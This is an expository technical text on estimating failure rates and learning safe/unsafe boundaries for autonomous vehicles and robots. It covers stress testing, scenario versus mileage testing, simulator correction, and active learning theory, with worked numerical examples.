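Like falsification, adaptive stress testing searches for failures and doesn't estimate p. A learning program controls the random events in a simulator, such as wind, sensor noise and pedestrians' movements, and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Ordinary falsification often looks for the worst violation instead, however unlikely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that likelihood matters because an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash would find plenty that no controller could avoid.

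Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system and reported the most likely near-collisions to the system's developers. A second version of the search runs a new system alongside an old one and looks for events in which only the new one fails. For road vehicles, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, was more efficient than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

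Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that in practice the search still tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same kinds of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, they found a wider range of failures.

Even a perfect search would not give p, the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to fail. If one car has a single failure sequence with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and another has 1,000 separate sequences at 1 in 100 million each, the search would report a more likely failure for the first car, although the second fails 100 times as often.

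Coverage figures have the same limitation. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reconstructed scenarios from Chinese crash records and searched them for conditions dangerous to Baidu's Apollo driving program. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, far more than random testing did, but that percentage doesn't indicate how often Apollo would crash in normal driving.

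Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware.Universe a competency test, similar to a driving exam, in which it passed 6 of 14 skills. It avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. They report a 95% confidence level for the test cases, but this differs from the confidence 1−δ used for failure rates. It assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and for the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. If the 36 cases had been random cut-ins, the binomial calculation would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than 8% of such cut-ins.

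| Method | Estimates a failure rate? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Yes | Correct natural frequencies, and some tests wherever failures can occur |
| Learned adversarial traffic, with weights | Yes | A realistic model of ordinary traffic |
| Multilevel splitting | Yes | A simulator that can restart mid-run, and danger that builds gradually |
| Adaptive stress testing | No, finds likely failures | A model of how likely each disturbance is |
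| Search over crash-derived scenarios | No, reports coverage | Reconstructed crashes |
| Competency test | No, gives a pass or fail for each skill | A list of skills and test cases |

### Scenarios or miles

Many companies prefer scenario-based testing, in which engineers divide the operating conditions into classes such as cut-ins, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, then run selected cases from each class. Mile-based testing lets situations arise as they do in ordinary driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe both with the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its natural distribution. If class i makes up a share Opᵢ of all scenarios and the car fails in a share θᵢ of that class, then

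θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ.

Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's scenarios involve a reversing vehicle, and the robot fails in 2% of those. Another 9% are road crossings, where it fails in 1 in 1,000, and the remaining 90% are plain pavement, where it fails in 1 in 10,000. The three classes contribute 200, 90 and 90 failures per million scenarios, so θ is 380 per million. Plain pavement contributes as much as road crossings, though few engineers would choose to test there. Without knowing each class's share of scenarios, engineers can't combine the results of scenario-based testing into an overall failure rate.

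Zhao and colleagues also compare how safe each approach leaves a car after engineers fix what they find. They adapt a model from software testing in which the car has a single fault, the first failure reveals it, and the repair removes it completely without creating another. If the fault makes the car fail with probability q in a random scenario, the expected failure probability after t mile-based tests is

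q(1−q)^t.

In scenario-based testing, the tester runs tᵢ tests in class i, each with a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected failure probability is then q times the product of (1−dᵢ)^tᵢ over all classes.

Scenario-based testing is more likely than mile-based testing to find a fault in a rare class of scenario, but less likely to find one in a common class. Suppose each approach runs 10,000 tests, scenario-based testing divides them equally among 100 classes, and a fault affects 1 in 100 cases within one class. Scenario-based testing then has a 63% chance of finding the fault, whichever class it is in. If the class is cut-ins, which make up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, mile-based testing would include about one cut-in and have a 1% chance of finding the fault. If the class is following another car, which makes up 20% of driving, mile-based testing would include about 2,000 such cases and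 almost certainly find the fault. In this example, the two approaches have about the same chance when the faulty class makes up 1 in 100 scenarios.

If a fault affects every class equally, scenario-based testing is better than random testing only if its chosen cases reveal the fault more often than random ones do. The number of faults found can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Engineers could fix hundreds of such faults and barely change p. The model leaves out repairs that fail or introduce new faults, but it still shows that selected scenarios are not always the better use of a test budget.

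### Correcting many simulated rollouts with a few real ones

All these methods depend on the simulator, which may be wrong. A tester can measure the error by running some situations both in simulation and in the real world. Suppose the delivery robot completes 90% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. In another 100 deliveries that the tester runs both ways, it completes 88 in simulation and 80 on the pavement. The simulator overestimated the completion rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 82%.

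Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is the average simulated result plus the average difference, real minus simulated, over the pairs. If all the situations are drawn independently from the same distribution, the estimate is unbiased, and a poor simulator only makes it less precise.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related technique, control variates, which also adjusts how much influence the simulator has. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the best such estimate is

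(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k+n)) × Var(F),

where F now stands for any measured result, such as a distance. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of real runs needed by 81%, and a correlation of 0.5 would cut it by 25%.

In one driving experiment, Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came, on average, to other vehicles at junctions. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated runs, plus 781 extra simulated runs, gave the same precision as 807 real runs alone. On a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and simulation hardly helped. They then trained a small network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, so its variance was only about 6% lower than with the 200 real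 runs alone.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents SureSim, a version for robot arms, and tests it on two controllers that pick up different objects. The tests used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, plus hundreds of extra simulated trials. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% for one controller, where the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and by more than 20% for the other, where it was 0.59. When the second controller faced only easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and SureSim no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. Adding simulated trials stopped helping fairly soon, because the simulator's error could be estimated only from the 60 pairs.

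These savings are smaller than the control-variate formula would suggest, partly because SureSim's confidence intervals hold for any number of trials. According to the paper, control-variate intervals that use an estimated variance can miss the true average more often than stated. In its experiments, these misses became more common as simulated runs were added. SureSim's theorem requires the real and simulated objects to come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchenware, and the extra simulated ones came from online libraries, so the guarantee applies only approximately.

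Both sets of savings concern averages, such as a typical distance or a task score. Rare failure rates are much harder to estimate. Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs and the simulator agrees with reality every time. By the rule of three, the simulator could still miss a real failure in up to 3% of rollouts, so even a million simulated runs without a failure can't show that p is below 3%. Without other evidence about the simulator, showing that p is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 real rollouts, as many as a test with no simulator.

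Zhao and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%. An improved simulator gives 2.9%, which passes their test for agreement with the real rate to within 2 percentage points. Another 50,000 simulated scenarios give an interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulator's rate, but the real rate is still uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. For very rare failures, a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly shows none will appear to agree with it. Zhao and colleagues would therefore add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its makers built it, but they leave the method for combining that evidence with test results to future work.

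## How disagreement-based querying saves labels

The counts so far concern the failure probability p. A tester may instead want to know which conditions are safe. Each check then labels one situation safe or unsafe, and a program uses these labels to build a classifier that predicts the label of every other situation. The tolerance ε now limits the classifier's error, which is the chance that it mislabels a situation drawn from the operating conditions. In active learning, the program also chooses which situations to check. This cuts the number of checks from thousands to about ten for some kinds of border between safe and unsafe, but saves almost no checks for others.

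### Checking only where the label is still open

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, described the basic method, which they called selective sampling. It starts with a family of possible classifiers, such as all the rules of the form "safe below this speed, unsafe above it". It assumes that one member of the family labels every situation correctly and that every check is correct. The method then repeats four steps:

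1. Keep every classifier that agrees with all the labels so far. This set is the version space.
2. Draw a situation from the operating conditions without checking it.
3. If all the remaining classifiers give it the same label, accept that label and move on. The correct classifier is one of them, so the label must be right.
4. If any two of them differ, request a check and discard every classifier that gave the wrong answer.

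The region of disagreement is the set of situations on which at least two remaining classifiers differ. It shrinks as labels arrive, so a tester who checks situations at random will use more and more checks on situations whose labels are already certain, while selective sampling skips them.

The method helps only if situations are much easier to obtain than labels. This is usually true for vehicles, because a car records thousands of approaches to junctions in ordinary driving, but a reviewer needs minutes to judge each one.

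### The speed above which a car cannot stop

In a simple example, a car's sensors detect a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. The car can stop in time from low speeds but not from high ones, and a tester wants to find the limit. The test situations differ only in the car's speed, and the tester knows from driving records how common each speed is.

The tester first checks the median speed, say 30 mph. If the car stops, it would also stop from any lower speed, so this check settles half of all situations. The next check is at the speed that only a quarter of approaches exceed, perhaps 38 mph. If the car hits the obstacle, the fastest quarter is unsafe too, and only the quarter between 30 and 38 mph remains unsettled. Each check halves what is left, so after 10 checks only 1/1,024 of all situations (just under 0.1%) is unsettled. The tester can then set the limit at the highest speed from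 which the car stopped, and any errors will be safe speeds labelled unsafe.

With random checks, the tester would also set the limit at the highest speed from which the car stopped. This limit is wrong for more than 0.1% of situations only if every check missed the 0.1% of situations just below the true limit. The chance of that after n checks is 0.999^n, the same as for a clean test record, so 95% confidence again requires 2,995 checks. At a tolerance of 0.01%, random checking needs almost 30,000 checks and binary search needs 14.

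The tester doesn't need to know the exact distribution of speeds. A log of 2,995 randomly chosen approaches, sorted by speed, has 2,996 places where the limit could fall, and 12 checks are enough to find the right one. Those 12 checks determine all 2,995 labels, so the result has the same 95% guarantee as checking every approach.

Selective sampling goes through the log in random order instead of looking for the middle, and requests a check only when an approach's speed falls between the fastest safe speed and the slowest unsafe speed found so far. The tenth approach needs a check only if its speed is closer to the true limit than all earlier ones on the same side, which has a probability of at most 2/10. For the hundredth, the probability is at most 2/100. Over the whole log, these probabilities add up to about 16 checks, only slightly more than binary search needs.

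As with other hand-picked tests, the share of these checks that end in a collision is not an estimate of p.

### How large the region of disagreement can be

Most borders between safe and unsafe situations depend on more than one measurement, so the tester can't sort the situations and find the border by binary search. Selective sampling still works, but the number of labels it saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining classifiers get closer to the correct one. The disagreement coefficient, θ, which Steve Hanneke proposed in 2007, measures this.

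Let h* be the correct classifier and P the probability under the operating conditions. The distance between two classifiers is the probability that they give a random situation different labels. The ball B(h*, r) contains every classifier in the family within distance r of h*. For any set V of classifiers, DIS(V) is the region of disagreement, the set of situations on which two members of V differ. In the form that *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses, the coefficient is

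θ = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r over all r > ε.

If θ is small, nearly correct classifiers disagree on only a small share of situations. If θ is large, each classifier may make few errors, but the errors can differ so much between classifiers that at least two of them disagree on almost every situation.

For the stopping speed, a classifier is within distance r of the correct one if at most a fraction r of all situations fall between its limit and the true limit. Its limit can be too high or too low, so these classifiers disagree on a strip of probability r on each side of the true limit. The region of disagreement therefore has probability 2r, and dividing by r gives θ = 2.

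A linear separator adds up several measurements with different weights and labels a situation unsafe if the total exceeds a cutoff. Its border is a straight line for two measurements and a flat surface in k dimensions for k measurements. When the situations are spread evenly in all directions and the border passes through their centre, θ grows with the square root of k. It is 2 for two measurements, about 7 for 10 and about 25 for 100. Tilting the border slightly changes the labels in a thin wedge. The wedges from all such tilts fill a band around the border, and this band becomes larger relative to each wedge as k increases.

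These values depend on how the situations are distributed. If they all lie on a circle and every one is safe, a straight line can cut off a short arc anywhere on the circle. Each such line is nearly correct, but for every situation, some of these lines disagree about whether it is safe, so θ is 1/ε. Researchers have also bounded θ for other families, including decision trees in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026).

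### The number of checks when every label is correct

The other quantity in the bound is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, d, which is the largest number of situations that the family can label in every possible way. For speed limits, d is 1, because a limit can label a single speed safe or unsafe, but it can't label a slower speed unsafe and a faster one safe. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3, and for flat borders through the centre with k measurements, it is k. A family with a larger d can fit more complicated borders, but ruling out the wrong ones takes more labels.

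With random checks, a number of order d/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for every classifier that fits the labels to have an error of at most ε. Selective sampling needs a number of order

θ · d · log(1/ε),

again up to logarithmic factors. The lecture notes of Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), *Active Learning*, draw the main consequence, which is that a constant θ gives an exponential improvement over random checks.

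The proof works in rounds. Let Δ be the probability of the region of disagreement at the start of a round. The tester checks random situations inside the region until every remaining classifier is wrong on less than 1/(2θ) of it. This takes about θ·d checks, by the result for random checks with 1/(2θ) in place of ε. All the remaining classifiers are correct outside the region, so their error over all situations is less than Δ/(2θ). They therefore lie in a ball of that radius around the correct classifier. By the definition of θ, the region of disagreement for such a ball has probability at most θ times the radius, or Δ/2.

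Each round thus uses about θ·d checks to halve the region's probability. After log₂(1/ε) rounds, that probability is at most ε. Any remaining classifier can be wrong only inside the region, so its error rate is also at most ε.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the random bound is 1/(θε) times the selective one. For flat borders with 100 evenly spread measurements, this factor is about 40 at a tolerance of 0.1% and only 4 at a tolerance of 1%. When θ reaches 1/ε, the factor is 1 and the bounds no longer imply a saving.

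### What the star number adds

To calculate θ, the tester has to know the distribution of situations and make assumptions about the correct classifier. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) asked how many labels the best possible method needs in the worst case over all distributions and all correct classifiers. When the labels have no noise, the answer depends mainly on what they call the star number, s, which depends only on the family of classifiers.

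The star number is the largest number of situations for which the family contains one base classifier and, for each situation, another classifier that differs from the base on that situation but on none of the others. For example, suppose at most one of 1,000 situations is unsafe, and the family allows it to be any of them. A check that comes back "safe" then rules out only the situation checked, so in the worst case the tester has to check nearly all of them, however they choose which to check.

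Speed limits have a star number of 2, because moving the limit past a distant speed also changes the labels of all the speeds in between. An unsafe band is much harder to find. For example, a robot's camera might fail only when the sun is between two angles. If that band can be arbitrarily narrow, it could lie between any two angles the tester has checked, so the star number is infinite. If the tester knows that the band covers at least a fraction w of the range, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is between about 2/w and 2/w + 2.

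Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of checks needed is at least of the order of the star number s or 1/ε, whichever is smaller, where ε is the error tolerance. If s is finite, some method needs only order log(1/ε) checks as the tolerance shrinks. If s is infinite, every method needs about 1/ε checks for some distributions, nearly as many as random checking. The worst-case value of θ over all distributions equals s, and the same is true of most other measures in the field. A flat border can therefore have a small θ when situations are evenly spread but an infinite s, because other distributions, such as situations lying on a circle, are much harder.

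These results assume that the tester picks situations from a log, but a simulator can also create situations that never occurred. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare the two. For straight lines in a plane, being able to create any situation reduces the number of checks from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). This holds even for situations on a circle, because the tester can locate the line by checking points away from the circle. There is no such reduction for bands, because a narrow band is as hard to find in a simulator as in a log.

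| Border between safe and unsafe | VC dimension | Star number | Worst case, choosing from a log | Worst case, creating any situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, such as a speed | 1 | 2 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Band covering at least 10% of the range | 2 | 20 to 22 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Band of any width | 2 | Infinite | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Straight line, two measurements | 3 | Infinite | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |

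The last two columns show how the number of checks grows as ε shrinks, not the number itself. The advantage of a simulator also depends on the strong assumption that the robot's limit keeps the same shape under artificial conditions. Suppose a delivery robot's limit is a straight line for the speeds and slopes found in town. The tester can use artificial combinations of speed and slope to locate that line only if it stays straight for those combinations too. Wang and Dughmi mention a related objection, that artificial situations may be unnatural or hard to interpret.

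### When labels are noisy

Even the best classifier in the family may disagree with some real labels. A reviewer may misjudge a recording. The description of a situation may omit something important, such as whether the road is wet, so that the same description covers a car that stops in time from 35 mph and one that doesn't. The correct border may also be curved when the family contains only straight lines. The best classifier's error is ν, and the tester now wants a classifier whose error is at most ν + ε.

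If one contradiction were enough to discard a classifier, a single bad label could eliminate the best one. In 2006, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published a more tolerant method called A², for "agnostic active". It still requests labels only where the remaining classifiers disagree, but it discards a classifier only when the labels show with high confidence that another is better. According to Hanneke's *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), A² is never significantly worse than random checking.

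Later methods of this kind need a number of labels of order

θ · d · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)),

up to logarithmic factors. The term ν²/ε² comes from places where the labels are close to a coin toss. Suppose two classifiers differ only on approaches at dusk, which make up 2% of situations, and reviewers call 55% of these unsafe and 45% safe. The better classifier labels them all unsafe and is wrong on 0.9% of all situations, while the other is wrong on 1.1%. To be 95% sure of picking the better one by majority, the tester needs about 271 labels from dusk approaches. Random checks would have to include about 13,500 situations to collect that many.

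In general, the two classifiers differ on about a fraction ν of situations, so an overall advantage of ε corresponds to an advantage of about ε/ν within that fraction. Detecting a bias of size ε/ν in a coin takes about (ν/ε)² tosses. No method can avoid this factor. Hanneke and Yang prove a lower bound on the number of labels that contains ν²/ε² multiplied by the sum of d and a term for the confidence level.

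With noisy labels, a tighter tolerance therefore requires many more checks. When ν is 1% and ε is 0.1%, ν²/ε² is 100, while the corresponding term for random checking, ν/ε², is 10,000. The tester still needs about 100 times fewer checks, before accounting for θ. But reducing ε to 0.01% multiplies both figures by 100, whereas with perfect labels it would add only a few checks to the binary search. At that point, improving label accuracy may help more than collecting more labels, since halving ν cuts the leading term to a quarter.

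Checking the same recording again doesn't necessarily help, because the reviewer may repeat the same mistake. Hanneke and Yang's method divides the situations into small cells in which the correct label is almost always the same, requests labels for several situations in a cell and takes the majority. They show that this removes θ from the ν²/ε² term, provided that the family contains the best possible classifier and the only problem is noise in the labels. When the family doesn't contain that classifier, as when it has only straight lines but the true border is curved, their bound still had an extra factor, and they left open whether anyone could remove it.

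*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) presents a method whose leading term is smaller than that of random checking for every family, by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier general bounds guaranteed an improvement only when θ or a similar measure was small.

"Always better" refers only to the leading term. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound also includes the smaller of the star number s and 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, and no method can remove this term. If a family has an infinite star number, this term is the larger one whenever ν is below roughly √ε, which is about 3% for a tolerance of 0.1%. The new result therefore helps little when labels are very accurate and failures may lie in a narrow band. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that, with noisy labels, a similar problem arises for flat borders when the unsafe label is rare.

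### Why the theorem doesn't cover neural networks

Selective sampling requires the tester to know where any two remaining classifiers differ. This is easy for speed limits, where two numbers describe the whole version space. But nobody can list every neural network that fits a set of labels, so Cohn and colleagues already had to approximate the region where those networks differ.

The simplest approximation is to train one network and request labels where its output is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Cohn and colleagues showed how this can fail with an example in which the network had to learn a region made up of two separate triangles. The first random sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle, and the network assigned high confidence to its wrong classification of that area. The next ten rounds of queries all concentrated on the left-hand triangle, and the network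 never learned the other. In safety testing, the missed triangle could correspond to an entire class of dangerous situations.

Their own method used two networks. Both had to fit the labels, but one was trained to classify as little of the remaining space as possible as positive, and the other as much as possible. The program requested labels where the two differed. On an artificial problem with 25 inputs, the error fell almost exponentially with the number of labels until it was below 1.5%. A more realistic problem was to predict whether an electrical power system was at risk of overload. After 500 random labels, the program had one chance to select 2,000 more. The resulting error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random labels, which is a real but small gain.

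A common method is to train an ensemble, perhaps five networks with different random starting weights, and request labels where they disagree. This resembles selective sampling, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. In selective sampling, a label is proved correct when all the remaining classifiers agree on it. Five networks can agree on a wrong label, because they are only five examples from an enormous version space, and sharing a training method and data tends to make them err in the same places. If none of the training labels involved a school bus with its stop arm out, all five networks might classify that situation as safe, and the program would then never request the label that could correct them.

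A larger ensemble wouldn't solve this. A big network can often fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every unchecked situation, some networks that fit all the existing labels classify it as safe and others classify it as unsafe. The true region of disagreement then covers almost everything, and following the rule exactly would save almost no checks. Cohn and colleagues warned that for complex networks the region may start to shrink only once the network has learned most of what it needs. Ensembles save labels in practice because they cover only a small part of the version space, which is also why they lose the guarantee.

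*Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu's 2023 doctoral dissertation, gives algorithms for neural networks that are guaranteed to need close to the smallest possible number of labels. If the classifier may also decline to answer for a small penalty, the reduction in labels becomes exponential. But these results apply only to Zhu's algorithms and depend on extra assumptions about the networks and the border to be learned, so they don't cover an ensemble that a company has trained on its driving logs.

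A tester who uses an ensemble can still measure how often its unanimous answers are wrong by checking a random sample of the situations on which all five networks agree. The failure-free bound applies here too, so 299 such checks without an error would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong.

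## Why certifying a rare failure costs more than learning a boundary

When failures are rare, proving that one has learned the border between safe and unsafe situations usually takes far more safety checks than learning it.

### Finding a good classifier and knowing that it is good

*The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan, 2010) defines separate counts for learning an accurate classifier and for verifying its accuracy. The verifiable label complexity is the number of checks a method needs to output, with probability 1−δ, both a classifier and a correct upper bound on its error that is no larger than the tolerance ε. The true label complexity is the number needed for the classifier's error to be at most ε with that probability, whether or not the tester can tell. The two numbers are usually the same up to a constant factor when the checks are random, but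 they can be very different when the method chooses what to check.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera fails when the sun is between two angles. Balcan and colleagues describe a simple method for locating such a band, which checks random situations until one fails and then runs a binary search for each edge. If the band covers 1% of deliveries, finding the first failure takes about 100 checks on average. Locating each edge to within 0.05% of deliveries then takes at most 11 more, so about 120 checks bring the error below 0.1%. Making the tolerance ten times tighter adds only eight checks.

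If the camera works at every angle, the method never finds a failure and never reaches the binary searches. Its provisional answer, "always safe", was right before the first check, so the true label complexity is zero. But to rule out a failure band that covers 0.1% of deliveries, the tester has to check most of the 1,000 slices where it could lie. Verification takes the most checks when there are no failures to find.

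Researchers had earlier concluded that active learning did not help with bands and many flat boundaries, but their counts included the labels needed to verify a boundary's accuracy. Balcan and colleagues studied the true label complexity, which counts only the labels needed to learn an accurate boundary. They showed that for any family with a finite VC dimension, some active method has a true label complexity that grows more slowly than 1/ε as the error tolerance ε shrinks. The improvement is often exponential, though they also constructed a family with a VC dimension of 1 for which it is not.

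This result is of little use for a safety claim, which has to state a bound on the error. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, calls a method "self-verifying" if it determines for itself how many labels it needs to reach a given accuracy. For some correct classifiers and distributions, no self-verifying method does better than random checking. The figure of 120 checks in the sun example also depends on the width of the band, which the tester doesn't know. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction disappears if the number of checks isn't allowed to depend on such unknown quantities. A company that has to fix its number of tests in advance must allow for the narrowest band that matters, which brings the number back to about 1/ε.

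### A failure hidden in one of 1,000 cells

Failures can also be isolated, without the neighbours and edges that a band has. Suppose the delivery robot's operating conditions divide into 1,000 equally likely cells, each a combination of weather, hour and type of street. The robot fails in every situation in one cell and nowhere else, and nothing indicates which cell it is.

By the failure-free bound, a tester who draws situations at random needs 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of finding the failure. A tester who chooses freely can avoid checking the same cell twice. Shuffling the list of cells and checking the first 950 gives this tester a 95% chance of finding the bad cell, with about a third as many checks.

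Changing the order of the chosen checks wouldn't help, because each "safe" result rules out only one cell. The proportion of checks avoided by choosing cells instead of sampling them randomly also doesn't grow as failures become rarer. With a million cells, the tester would need 950,000 chosen checks or about 3 million random ones.

Even the threefold saving requires that one check be enough to tell whether a cell is bad. If only some situations in the bad cell lead to a failure, the tester has to go through the list of cells several times, and choosing cells becomes little better than drawing at random.

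| Share of situations in the bad cell that fail | Random checks for a 95% chance of a failure | Checks cell by cell | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,995 | 950 | 3.2 times |
| Half | 5,990 | 4,400 | 1.4 times |
| One in ten | 29,956 | 28,446 | 1.05 times |

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), which studies classifiers that must work under several distributions, proves a more general version of this limit. The proof considers a run in which every check returns the base classifier's answer, here "safe". A method that makes few checks will probably leave most cells unchecked. If the failure is in one of two unchecked cells, the answers are the same in both cases, and no single classifier is accurate enough for both. Any method that makes fewer checks than a twentieth of the star number therefore has a substantial chance of failing. For 1,000 cells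 that is 50 checks, compared with 950 from the direct calculation, but the argument also applies to problems that aren't divided into cells.

The disagreement coefficient θ, which compares the size of the region where classifiers disagree with their distance from the correct classifier, shows the same difficulty with bands. Suppose the true band covers a fraction w of all situations. Classifiers much closer to the truth than w can differ from it only near the band's two edges, so they disagree on a small region. At a distance just above w, however, a classifier can omit the true band and include a very narrow band anywhere else. Because that narrow band could contain any situation, the region of disagreement covers everything and θ is about 1/w. This makes θ about 10 for a band covering 10% of situations and about 1,000 for one covering 0.1%. If the robot has no bad band, θ is 1/ε and the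 bound for selective sampling doesn't guarantee fewer checks than random sampling.

### Assumptions that restore the saving

Real failures usually have more structure than this, and a tester who knows something about them can skip many checks. But that knowledge has to be true of the controller being tested, and for a learned controller it may not be.

Monotonicity reduces the number of checks the most. It means that the tester can order the 1,000 cells from easiest to hardest, and a robot that handles one cell also handles every easier one. A single safe result in the hardest cell then shows that all 1,000 are safe. If the robot fails there, ten more checks find the boundary. Speed gives such an order when only the brakes matter, because a faster car needs more room to stop. A learned controller may not follow that order. If its training data included many fast roads and few car parks, it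 might brake in time at 30 mph and too late at 8 mph.

If the safety margin changes smoothly with operating conditions, one check can also clear nearby conditions. Suppose the rule is to stay 0.5 metres from people, and at one sun angle the robot passes a pedestrian at 0.7 metres, a margin of 0.2 metres. If the margin can change by at most 0.02 metres per degree, that check clears ten degrees on either side, and five such checks cover a range of 90 degrees. The number of checks grows quickly with more measurements, since five values for each of six measurements make 15,625 combinations. The smoothness assumption fails if the robot detects the pedestrian at one angle and misses her at the next, because the distance then drops abruptly from 0.7 metres to zero. The tester also has to know the margin's maximum rate of change, which nobody can determine from a neural network's training data.

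The tester may also know roughly where the boundary lies. Suppose the 1,000 cells form a grid of 40 speeds and 25 distances to an obstacle, and failures occur only along the line where braking is barely sufficient. A line that rises steadily passes through at most 64 cells, so checking 61 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a single bad cell. This tester would not check the easy cells away from the line, where a learned controller might still fail because it misclassifies a shadow as a kerb.

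The last kind of help is a starting failure, perhaps from a crash report or a stress test. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* analyzes how much this helps when the border is flat and only a fraction p of situations is unsafe. Without a starting failure, the tester needs about 1/p checks to find the first unsafe situation. A tester with a few random unsafe examples and a simulator that can create any situation can skip this search. The number of remaining checks is proportional to the number of measurements k and grows only with powers of log(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks.

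A tester who can only choose situations from a log gains much less. When situations have many measurements, any two in the log are almost unrelated, so the first failure barely helps the tester find the second, which takes about another 1/p checks. The tester needs about k failures before their average points reliably towards the unsafe side. The total is of order k/p checks, up to logarithmic factors, unless the log is exponentially large. For 100 measurements and a p of 0.1%, that is on the order of 100,000 checks. With perfect labels, a tester using a simulator could also find a first failure quickly by creating absurdly extreme situations, but according to the paper, even a tiny amount of label noise can defeat this method.

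A tester who starts from a known failure can find only the border around that failure. If the robot also fails in another cell for an unrelated reason, the tester must search for that cell from scratch.

### What wrong labels cost

All these counts assume correct labels. If even the best classifier in the family disagrees with a fraction ν of the labels, the bound on the number of checks includes a factor of ν²/ε². When ν is 2% and ε is 0.1%, this factor is 400, whereas the corresponding term for perfect labels, log(1/ε), is about 7.

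Kääriäinen first proved in 2006 that no method can avoid the factor ν²/ε² in the worst case, and *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) strengthened the lower bound to dν²/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For a boundary with d = 10, the tester therefore needs on the order of 4,000 labels.

The usual reply is that people can correct random mistakes by labelling the same situation more than once. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) describes another of Kääriäinen's results that supports this. If each label is wrong independently, with a probability below one half by a fixed margin, and the family of classifiers contains the best possible one, active learning needs about as many labels as it would without noise.

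Suppose a reviewer mislabels 2% of recordings at random. A binary search with ten checks then has an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer, and a single wrong answer may send the search to the wrong side of the boundary. If five reviewers label each recording independently and the majority decides, the chance of any wrong answer in the ten checks falls below 0.1%, and the search takes 50 labels instead of ten. In the hidden-cell test, a reviewer who misses 2% of failures at random raises the number of cells to check only from 950 to 970.

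Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the camera doesn't capture the robot's left wheels, and in 2% of deliveries a wheel drops off the kerb. Five reviewers watching the same recording will all give it the same wrong label, so ν remains 2% however many people the company hires. If the failure in the hidden cell is like this, checking all 1,000 cells won't reveal it. The company needs a different check, such as a tilt sensor.

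A family of classifiers that doesn't contain the true rule causes a similar problem, even when every label is correct. Suppose a tester has only two candidate rules for the delivery robot, "unsafe in rain" and "unsafe after dark", and neither is quite true. Where the rules differ, the first is right in 51% of situations and the second in 49%. To be 95% sure of choosing the better rule by majority, the tester needs about 6,800 labels from those situations. Labelling the same situation again doesn't help, because the first label was correct. According to Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, Kääriäinen showed that two classifiers are enough to rule out any improvement over the usual 1/ε² for random checks.

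They propose letting the classifier decline to answer, with a fixed loss slightly below the average loss from a coin toss. The tester then no longer has to settle situations in which the labels are split almost evenly. If θ is bounded, the number of labels grows only with the square of log(1/ε), even when the family is wrong. But if declining carries a loss of 0.49, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, the bound contains a factor of 10,000, so at a tolerance of 0.1% it guarantees little or no saving in labels. The bound also still contains θ, so declining to answer doesn't help to find a narrow band of failures.

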